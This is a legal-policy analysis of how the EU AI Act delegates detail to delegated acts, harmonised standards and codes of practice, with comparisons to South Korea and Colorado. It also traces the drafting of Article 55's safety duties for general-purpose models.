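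The Commission's November 2025 proposal left machinery in Section A. Parliament wanted to move some or all of the Section A laws to Section B because it feared that manufacturers would face overlapping requirements. The Council of the European Union recorded "near unanimous opposition" among governments on 22 April. Its Presidency argued that a targeted mechanism could remove the overlaps without changing how the Act applied to whole categories of products or further delaying the technical standards.

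At the trilogue of 28 April the Presidency offered Parliament six concessions, including the narrower definition of "safety component". It later called the package "very generous" and reported that Parliament had briefly seemed close to accepting it. Two days after the talks failed, the Presidency asked governments which further step they could support. Options B and C both added a deadline to the mechanism for dealing with overlaps, and option C also lengthened the list of requirements that the Commission could limit. Option D would move only machinery. The final law contains option D and the substance of option C, so Parliament got less than it had asked for but more than any single option on the Council's list.

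Under the European Parliament and Council text, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation. These acts must reflect the "relevant" AI Act requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and other matters, as well as its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

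Parliament and the Council have two months to object to these acts, and either can extend that period by two months. The Commission therefore has to adopt the acts by about the end of March 2028 to be sure of meeting the August 2028 deadline. The law sets no date for adoption itself, so a member state that saw the work falling behind in 2027 would have difficulty proving a breach before that deadline.

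#### What binds a forklift maker until then

Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, criticised the transfer in August in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI should detect people and trigger the emergency brake. The AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and there is no record to show why.

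The maker of such a forklift is not free of duties in the meantime:

- Until 19 January 2027, national laws under the 2006 Machinery Directive apply. The maker must assess the risks and design control systems so that faults do not create hazards, but these laws contain nothing specific to AI.
- From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation applies. It has its own rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An outside body must assess them, the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year.
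- From 2 August 2028, the new AI requirements apply as well, if the Commission has adopted them in time.

The missing record in the forklift example would therefore probably breach the Machinery Regulation from January 2027. The maker's best defence would be that its model stopped learning before sale and so does not "evolve". The wording allows that argument, but accepting it would exclude most of the systems that lawmakers seem to have had in mind. The Machinery Regulation does not yet require the maker to check whether its training data contained enough images of people half hidden by boxes, which the AI Act's rules on data would cover.

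Ståhl and Romani describe the period until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo", but it is partly unfair to blame the transfer for this. The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for all products in Annex I to 2 August 2028, so the forklift maker would have had no AI Act requirements to meet before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The transfer itself creates no gap as long as the Commission acts on time.

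Their point that standards are not law is stronger. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the standards or common specifications written for the AI Act is presumed to meet the machinery law's AI requirements. But there are hardly any such requirements until the delegated acts apply. Before then, a manufacturer may follow the standards voluntarily, but an authority can do little to one that doesn't.

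The transfer also means that Article 26 of the AI Act permanently stops applying to AI in machinery, regardless of the deadline. Article 26 gives duties to deployers of high-risk systems, including a duty on employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The delegated acts do not have to reflect it, and the Machinery Regulation mainly addresses those who make and sell machines. A warehouse that buys the forklift still has general duties under EU law on health and safety at work, including to inform and consult its employees, but not the specific duty to inform them before using high-risk AI.

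### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves even more of its central safety duty to the executive. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's life, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must report the results to the science ministry. The duty covers only systems trained with more computation than a figure "prescribed by Presidential Decree", and the Act does not set that figure.

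The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. It reportedly also requires a system to meet criteria on technical level and risk that the science minister sets by notice. The definition therefore depends partly on a notice two levels below the statute.

The South Korean constitution lets the President issue decrees on matters that a statute delegates with a specifically defined scope, a limit similar to the EU's rule on essential elements. The National Assembly can review a decree and object to it but cannot veto it, so the government could raise the threshold to 10^27 against the Assembly's wishes unless the Assembly amended the Act. Without a decree to set the threshold, Article 32 would have bound nobody. EU lawmakers instead wrote a number into Article 51 and let the Commission change it.

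The penalties are modest, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars). A company that breaches Article 32 can be fined only if it then disobeys a ministerial order to correct the breach. The science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

### When delegation is worth the risk

Delegated acts are quick only if the Commission wants to adopt them. Supporters of delegation usually argue that it is faster than legislation, because training methods change within months and a legislature that had to vote on every new benchmark would always be late. The EU's recent record is mixed. The Digital Omnibus, itself a piece of legislation, went from proposal to entry into force in a little over eight months. Its machinery amendments gave the Commission two years to adopt delegated acts, and the Commission took far longer than that to adopt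 the biocides criteria.

Expertise is a better argument for delegation. Few members of a parliament could say which tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, and the answer changes too often to fix in a statute. The Commission can ask its scientific panel, and Article 51 lets it add benchmarks to the compute threshold when they become reliable. The argument doesn't apply to whether a warehouse should tell its workers about a new AI system, because deciding that takes no technical knowledge.

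Critics worry that companies can weaken a rule during the later stage, when few journalists are watching. In the biocides case, opposition to the draft criteria preceded years of delay. The committees that vote on implementing acts publish the overall result but not how each government voted. However, the Commission usually publishes draft acts for four weeks of comment, as it did with the rules on which the Future of Life Institute commented. The Council's note that listed the machinery transfer as option D was restricted, and negotiators agreed on the transfer six days later. The public will probably have a better chance to influence the delegated acts than it had to influence the decision to require them.

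Inaction is the more serious danger, and the harm depends on which rule applies in the meantime. Providers above the 10^25 threshold keep their duties even if the Commission never changes it. But if the Commission misses its deadline for the delegated acts on machinery, lift makers will have to meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028 and forklift makers will not. Lawmakers could have prevented this by keeping machinery in Section A until the delegated acts applied. If the Commission then acted on time, the clause would have been unnecessary, but manufacturers would have lost nothing by it.

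## References to technical standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Parliament and the Council expected the detail to come from technical standards, so they neither specified that level in the Act nor left it to a delegated act. Private organisations write these standards, and companies may choose not to follow them. Two of these organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. Much of what Article 15 requires in practice will depend on what the committee's unelected experts write.

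### How the product-safety method works

Until the 1980s, European lawmakers wrote technical detail into the law itself. One directive, from 1974, deals only with the rear-view mirrors of tractors. Governments had to agree unanimously on each text, which could take years. In 1985 they adopted a different method, which the EU now uses for toys, lifts and many other products as well as for AI:

1. Parliament and the Council lay down broad requirements in a law.
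2. The Commission asks the standards bodies to turn the requirements into tests, measurements and procedures. The result is a harmonised standard.
3. Experts draft the standard, national standards institutes comment and vote on it, and CEN or CENELEC publishes it.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law. If the two match, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.
5. If a company follows the cited standard, authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

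The last step is the presumption of conformity, which Article 40 of the AI Act grants to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act describes a substantive review after CEN publishes a standard, and only the citation that follows this review triggers the presumption.

The method shaped the Act's language as well as its structure. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of the Commission's original wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for product-safety laws. Terms such as "placing on the market" were therefore used for physical goods long before anyone applied them to software.

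### What Article 15 fixes and what it leaves open

Parts of Article 15 can be applied without a technical standard. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and an official can check that they have done so by reading the instructions. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. The article also names attacks that security measures must address where appropriate, such as tampering with the training data.

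The article does not fix the required level of accuracy, the metric, the test data or the acceptable margin of error. These choices can change which system scores better. Suppose a benefits agency uses a system to flag possible fraud, and 100 of its 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A system that never flags anything classifies 9,900 claims correctly, so it is 99% accurate but finds no fraud. Another system flags 300 claims, including 80 of the fraudulent ones. It classifies only 9,760 claims correctly, or 97.6%, but it finds 80% of the fraud. Almost three quarters of the claims it flags, 220 of 300, are honest.

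A standard could require providers to report all of these figures, to test on a minimum number of cases and to give separate results for groups such as older claimants. It could also set a minimum score, though one minimum for hiring software, border control and exam marking would make little sense. A standard for all sectors is more likely to prescribe how each provider should choose, justify and test a minimum for its own product. Two providers could then follow the same standard and sell systems with very different error rates.

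Article 15 also gives the Commission a role in measurement, but the verb is weak, because the Commission "shall" only encourage the development of benchmarks, "as appropriate".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, provides that a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. "Deemed" is stronger than "presumed" because an authority can rebut a presumption with evidence, but it can challenge deemed compliance only by arguing that the system did not meet the conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, so the amendment mainly made it easier to find.

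### Who must prove what

A provider of a high-risk system must demonstrate compliance if an authority asks. Without a standard, the seller of the fraud detector has to explain why it chose its metric, why 97.6% is "appropriate" and why its tests were good enough. The authority may disagree on each point, and neither side can be sure how a court would decide.

A provider that relies on a cited standard only has to show that it followed the standard. The authority can dispute this using documents and repeat tests. Otherwise it must show that the system breaches Article 15 despite meeting the standard, which in effect means showing that the standard is inadequate. Under EU law, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard it considers inadequate, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

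Authorities can intervene against a dangerous product even if it follows a standard. Under Article 82, an authority that finds that a compliant system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company to deal with the risk. But the authority would have difficulty fining the company for the period before that finding, because the system complied with the Act.

Ignoring a standard is not a breach in itself, so the authority must still prove a breach of Article 15. In practice, though, the standard is likely to become the test of compliance. A provider that tested on 200 cases when the standard required 2,000 would need a good explanation.

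This drafting choice can also determine who inspects the product. Providers of most systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance, with or without standards. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards avoid an outside check. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering "all requirements" for high-risk systems. If even one requirement has no standard by August 2028, these manufacturers will have to pay for an outside assessment they could otherwise have avoided.

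### The Court's rulings on harmonised standards

Because private bodies write standards, it was long unclear whether the Court of Justice could interpret them. The question reached the Court in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. The builder had laid crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture, and the building cracked. The Irish Supreme Court asked how to apply the European standard for such rock, and whether the Court of Justice could interpret it.

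In October 2016 the Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law" because the standard determines whether the presumption of conformity applies. The Court also noted that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, since manufacturers could still prove compliance by other means.

The ruling also limited the presumption, which exists so that goods can move freely between member states. The presumption did not oblige the Irish courts to find that the rock was good enough under the contract. Therefore, if an employer buys hiring software that turns out to be useless, the seller cannot defeat a contract claim merely by pointing to a harmonised standard.

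If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them, but CEN's members sell them and claim copyright. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from coated objects. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

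The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). It repeated that the standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, since people must be able to check whether a product meets the law. Someone denied benefits could use this ruling to request the standard applied to the agency's fraud detector.

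The judgment concerned the Commission's refusal of a request for documents. It does not require CEN to put its standards online for free, and the Court did not decide whether copyright protects standards. The judgment also gives citizens little help while experts are still writing a standard, because a draft has no legal effect and is not yet part of EU law. Citizens therefore gain a right to the text only after the committee has made its choices.

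### Fixed and moving references

A law can refer to one edition of a standard or to whichever edition is current. The Official Journal cites the first AI Act standard as EN 18286:2026, where the year identifies the edition. If CEN and CENELEC revise the standard in 2029, companies that follow the new edition gain no presumption of conformity until the Commission has checked and cited that edition. Companies can keep relying on the 2026 edition until the Commission withdraws the old citation.

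A moving reference removes this check. The EU's 2014 tobacco directive requires laboratories to measure the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes by three standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It identifies the standards by number, without a year. ISO, a private body, can therefore revise the measuring method, and so change the practical effect of the legal limit, without a vote in Parliament.

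The ISO method for measuring cigarette emissions uses machines that leave open the tiny ventilation holes in the filter. Smokers' fingers and lips partly cover these holes, so a Dutch foundation argued that the results understate what people inhale. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the EU's tobacco directive requires the ISO method. It also held that such a standard cannot bind the general public unless the EU has published it in the Official Journal, though it can bind manufacturers that have access to it.

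Fixed references keep control with the Commission but can become outdated. In AI, a test that separates good systems from bad ones in 2026 may be too easy two years later, and a company could still keep its presumption of conformity by passing it. For a law that restricts companies, a fixed reference still seems the better choice, provided that the Commission reviews new editions quickly. A reference that updated automatically would let a standards committee loosen or tighten a legal duty on its own.

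### Common specifications as the fallback

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission set the detailed requirements itself by adopting common specifications through an implementing act. These carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

Companies have less freedom to depart from common specifications than from harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow a common specification "shall duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent, while Article 40 contains no such duty for harmonised standards. A common specification on accuracy would therefore be formally optional, but an authority could demand a justification from any provider that chose another method.

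The Commission may use this power only if two conditions are met. First, there must be a problem with the standards, for example that the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must not already cite a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect it to cite one "within a reasonable period".

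The missed deadlines satisfy the first condition for most of the AI requirements. The second condition is arguable, because CEN and CENELEC have kept promising delivery within about a year, and a court might consider that reasonable. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications under the Act. If it does, it must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, so they would only temporarily substitute for the standards bodies' work.

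### Where the AI standards stand in late 2026

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also removed a stage from the publication process, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The objection has some weight, because broad agreement among experts is one of the main reasons to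 trust a standard that no parliament has voted on.

One standard, EN 18286, is now in place. It sets quality management system requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026)). The other standards, including the one on accuracy and robustness, were still in development that month. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Providers of those models can rely on a code of practice, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

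Even EN 18286 may not give companies the presumption of conformity they expect. Article 17, which requires a quality management system, is in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 40(1) grants the presumption only for the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). The European Commission's 2025 request for the standards likewise described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, a company that follows EN 18286 has good evidence of sound quality management but no formal presumption that it complies with Article 17.

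The 2026 amendment supports the opposite reading. Its new sentence in Article 40(2), about standards that would help companies meet several laws at once, refers to a presumption of conformity with "Sections 2 and 3". Lawmakers therefore seem to have assumed that the presumption covers Article 17, though they did not add the two words to Article 40(1) that would have settled the matter.

The same new sentence provides that the Commission "shall request" these combined standards "without undue delay", but nothing obliges CEN and CENELEC to accept the request, or to finish on time if they do.

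### The proposal to start the duties when standards were ready

Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. By autumn 2025 it was clear that hardly any standards would be ready in time. In November the Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties to the standards' readiness. The duties would apply only after it adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Providers of Annex III systems would then have had six months to comply, and makers of regulated products twelve.

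According to the website Agent Liability EU's summary of the proposal, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for products, even if no decision came in time. A late decision could therefore have postponed them by at most 16 months and 12 months respectively.

| Text | Start for Annex III uses | Start for regulated products | Effect of late standards |
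|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | None on the date |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | Six months after the decision, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | Twelve months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | Start moves back, up to the final date |
| Final amendment, 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | None on the date |

The proposal would have let delays in JTC 21 postpone legal obligations. If the committee had needed another three months to settle the accuracy standard, and the Commission had waited, every provider of hiring software could have had three more months to comply. Many of the committee's experts work for companies that the Act will bind. Even experts acting in good faith would have had no reason to hurry if they wanted another round of comments.

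The Commission could have limited this effect by relying on guidelines or common specifications, since "adequate measures" did not have to mean a full set of standards. But "adequate" is open to dispute, so a company facing new duties in six months could have argued in court that the available measures were inadequate, and the law's start date would have been uncertain.

Governments disliked the uncertainty. In member states' comments of February 2026, published by the Council of the EU, Denmark welcomed definitive deadlines and asked for guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Ireland said a fixed and predictable extension was essential for legal certainty. The Council and Parliament both put fixed dates in their negotiating positions that March, and the final law contains them.

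The fixed dates are the same as the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so in removing the link to standards, lawmakers gave up any chance of an earlier start. For example, if the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 March 2027, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 September, three months earlier than they now will. That was possible but unlikely, because few standards were ready in late 2026.

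The European Union's amending regulation now addresses the readiness of supporting measures only in its preamble. Under recital 40, the Commission "should ensure" that these measures are in place in due time. As a recital, this creates no condition or duty. Article 15 will therefore bind providers in December 2027 even if the accuracy standard is still missing.

Lawmakers could postpone the dates again. They have already done so once, citing late standards, and companies may expect another delay. But a further delay would require a new proposal and votes in both Parliament and the Council, whereas under the Commission's plan the start would have moved back whenever the Commission did nothing.

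### The Act as a "legal exoskeleton"

Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because its binding law forms a hard shell around soft technical standards. They see this structure as a threat to both the Act's substance and its legitimacy. The articles use mandatory language and set large fines, but a private committee decides much of what companies must do to avoid those fines.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had made a similar criticism of the 2021 draft. They argued that standards bodies would do the real rule-making, and that companies have the money and staff to take part in them while groups that represent affected people often do not. They also pointed out that the European Parliament cannot veto harmonised standards. Its right to object is a weak substitute, because the Commission decides whether to act.

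The composition of JTC 21 supports part of this criticism. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of the members came from companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, concerned the committee's range of expertise and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). But CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

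Defenders of standards reply that companies cannot comply with "appropriate" until someone explains what it means. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. Small companies probably gain most, because a start-up cannot easily pay lawyers and statisticians to interpret Article 15. Affected people can benefit too, since an authority can check whether a company passed a specific test more easily than whether it met a vague requirement.

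Both sides are partly right, because a standard on accuracy involves both technical and political questions. Statisticians are better placed than members of parliament to settle the technical ones, such as how to calculate the share of honest claimants that a fraud detector flags. But the number of honest people an agency may wrongly accuse to catch one fraudster is a political question. If the standard sets a limit, a private committee has made that choice. If it only requires the provider to set and document its own limit, the provider has made the choice, and the presumption of conformity then protects it.

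*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explained that the new standards must deal with risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas existing international standards on AI often focus on risks to the organisation that uses it. A company could comply fully with such an existing standard by protecting its own reputation and finances.

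Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act depend most on technical standards for their detail. Lawmakers wrote the detail themselves for the prohibitions in Article 5, the duty to register exempted systems and the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so these provisions work without a standard. The less detailed provisions are still law, even before the standards are ready. A provider whose fraud detector flags mostly innocent people cannot defend itself by pointing out that CEN, the European standards body, has not finished its work.

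Courts have limited control over standards. Under *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice can interpret a standard, but only if a case reaches it. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, which makes the Court's role less clear than in data protection. An applicant who suspects that an accuracy standard is too lenient has no obvious way to raise this in court.

### Colorado's defence for following the NIST framework

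Colorado tried another way of linking legal duties to outside standards. Its AI law, SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law drew on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

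A company accused of a violation could defend itself by proving that it had discovered and corrected the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the latest version of the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The law also required deployers to have a risk management programme and used the same frameworks to judge whether it was reasonable. California's 2025 law on frontier models makes lighter use of standards, requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate them.

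The Colorado defence protected companies less than the EU's presumption does. If an EU provider follows a cited standard, the authority must prove that the system is defective, whereas a company using the Colorado defence carried the burden of proof throughout. Colorado also had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, but companies qualified for it by meeting the statute's own requirements, not by following NIST.

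It would also have been hard to prove compliance with the framework. NIST organised it around four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and wrote it as advice. It set no threshold for compliance, so a company and the state's attorney general could easily have disagreed about whether a given programme complied.

The words "latest version" tied the defence to the framework as NIST revised it. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A federal agency could therefore have changed the terms of a defence in a state law against discrimination without any vote in Colorado.

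None of this ever took effect. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law reportedly relies on notices, explanations and human review, and drops the risk management duties and the NIST defence.

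## Safety duties for the most capable models: from negotiating drafts to the code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models. No technical standards exist yet for general-purpose models, so a voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to meet these duties. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of them. Negotiators added them later and settled most of the wording in the two weeks before the December 2023 deal.

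### The first versions: Article 4b and Article 28b

Governments began with the problem of how to divide responsibility between a model's provider and the companies that build on it. A company that builds hiring software on someone else's model must meet the high-risk requirements, but it may know little about how the model was trained. In a draft of May 2022, the Council of the EU (2022) wrote that providers of general-purpose systems "should cooperate, as appropriate, with final providers", but it put this in a recital, which has no binding force of its own.

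Governments adopted a firmer position in December 2022. Under Article 4b, general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes "shall comply" with the high-risk requirements, and breaches could lead to fines. But the duty would not bind anyone until an implementing act by the Commission applied. The Commission had 18 months to adopt that act, which would adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems. Article 4c also exempted providers that in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions.

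Even with the implementing act in place, Article 4b would have left out many of the dangers that worry safety researchers. Its requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, were the same as those for hiring tools and exam software. The Council's text did not separately address models that could help someone design a pathogen.

Companies had asked for less than this. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". OpenAI wanted the rules to depend on how a model was used. In a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which *Time* magazine later published, it argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways.

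Parliament's position of June 2023 dealt with the model directly. It passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the procedure file of the European Parliament and Council. Under Article 28b, a provider had to meet a list of requirements before supplying a "foundation model", Parliament's term for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), the article bound providers, whether or not they charged for the model, but not users.

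Article 28b required providers to "demonstrate" that they had identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to design the model for appropriate levels of safety, predictability and "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct it. Providers of generative models had to train them with adequate safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of copyrighted training data, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

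The word "demonstrate" made the duty strong because the provider had to produce the evidence. A provider that could not show it had looked for a foreseeable risk would have been in breach. But the article repeatedly used the word "appropriate", and it let providers document risks they could not mitigate and still release the model. It also applied to every foundation model regardless of size, so a small company would have had much the same duties as OpenAI.

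### France, Germany and Italy ask for self-regulation

The question was still open after the first four trilogues, according to a Council of the EU note (2024). By then negotiators were discussing a tiered approach, with extra duties only for the most powerful models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed it. Euractiv reported that Parliament's officials left a meeting early in protest.

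The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do, its limits and how its developer tested it. They would face no sanctions at first, but a system of sanctions could follow if they broke the code.

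The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" is puzzling, because a developer that writes its own safety rules and faces no penalty for ignoring them has no obligation that a regulator can enforce. A duty to publish a model card, however, could bind, because anyone can check whether the card exists.

The governments' position was close to that of two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate applications rather than models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, also campaigned against the rules. They had two reasonable arguments. Most of the harm from a model, as with a programming language, depends on what people build with it, and new paperwork is harder on a young company with few lawyers than on Google.

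Businesses were divided, however. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, asked for binding rules on the largest models. It feared that the burden would otherwise fall on its members, who build products on models they cannot inspect or repair. Its argument seems the better one when risks originate in training, because a start-up that rents access to a model can restrict its own product but can't remove knowledge of pathogens from the underlying model.

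### Two drafts in nine days

Spain, which held the Council Presidency, circulated a compromise draft on 28 November. The Council of the EU described the draft's provisions as containing "only very limited obligations" and introducing codes of practice. But under the draft, providers of models with systemic risk "shall" assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. This wording became the centre of Article 55.

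It combined this duty with generous ways of complying. A provider that followed a Commission-approved code would have gained a presumption of conformity, as it would by following a harmonised standard. A provider that stayed outside the code could have relied on "relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". This came close to what the three governments wanted, since a company could have pointed to an industry pledge that it had helped to write, although the Commission could still have rejected the pledge as inadequate.

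By 6 December, the first day of the last trilogue, both provisions had disappeared. That day's draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but reserved the presumption for harmonised standards. It added duties to evaluate models, test them adversarially (by deliberately trying to make them misbehave) and record energy consumption, and dropped a duty to help the Commission draw up codes, bringing the total from four to six. It also lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, so the duties would apply to more models.

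Some changes in the same draft helped companies. The November text required evaluation of every general-purpose model, whereas the December text required it only of models with systemic risk. The November text also provided that codes "shall cover" the duties in the law. The December text replaced this obligation of result with an obligation of effort on officials: the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, "shall aim to ensure" that codes cover those duties.

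The table follows the duty through each version.

| Version | Who must act | Main verb | Required action | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 (Article 4b) | Providers of general-purpose systems that may have high-risk uses | Shall comply | Meet adapted high-risk requirements, once an implementing act applies | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Parliament, June 2023 (Article 28b) | Providers of all foundation models | Shall demonstrate | Identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks before release | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
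| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Developers of foundation models | Commit | Follow a code of conduct and publish model cards | None at first |
| Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Shall assess and mitigate | Also report incidents, secure the model and help draw up codes | A percentage of turnover, left blank |
| Compromise draft, 6 December 2023 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Shall assess and mitigate | Also evaluate and attack-test the model, report incidents, secure it and record energy use | Not in this draft |
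| Final Article 55, 2024 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Shall assess and mitigate | Also evaluate and attack-test the model, report incidents and secure it | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### From the December draft to the final text

The political deal of 9 December left officials to finish the wording, and several of the later changes affect enforcement.

One change to the definition of systemic risk strengthened the duty. The December draft required a significant impact on the market due to the model's reach "and" its actual or foreseeable harmful effects, and the final text replaced "and" with "or". The draft wording would have let a provider argue that a dangerous model with few users posed no systemic risk. Foreseeable harm is now enough to meet this part of the definition, even if hardly anyone uses the model yet.

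The European Parliament and Council also weakened the rule for providers outside the code. The December draft required these providers to show alternative means of compliance "for approval of the Commission", which Parliament and Council changed to "for assessment by the Commission". Had approval been necessary, a company would have been in difficulty from the start if the Commission had not accepted its methods. Under "assessment", the company can go ahead while the Commission examines its methods, and the Commission has to find fault with them to stop the company.

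The article also no longer includes the duty to report energy use. Providers must still record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, so the change mainly affects where officials have to look for that information.

The changes had opposing effects on whether the duty covered models that a company keeps for itself. The December draft added risks from "development", which extended the duty to the training stage. The final text then dropped "putting into service", the phrase that would most naturally have covered purely internal use.

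The final text covers far fewer companies than Parliament's Article 28b and replaces "demonstrate" with verbs that leave more for the regulator to prove. It is considerably stronger than the Council's Article 4b, because it addresses dangers unrelated to high-risk uses and its duties do not depend on an implementing act. The three governments got the code they wanted, but the law behind it contains binding duties and fines.

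### What the AI Office could prove under Article 55

Article 55(1) has four points, each with its own verbs.

Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing. Failure to document testing is the easiest breach for the AI Office to prove, because it can ask for the records, and a provider that has none is in breach even if it ran the tests. Poor testing is harder to prove because the field has few standardised protocols, so a provider can argue that its own method was as good as any. The "state of the art" requirement becomes stricter over time, and tests that were respectable in 2024 may not satisfy it two years later.

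The testing must take place "with a view to" identifying and mitigating systemic risks, so a provider that tests carefully but misses a danger has not breached this point. A provider has probably breached it if it tests only for rude language and never for whether the model helps with weapons.

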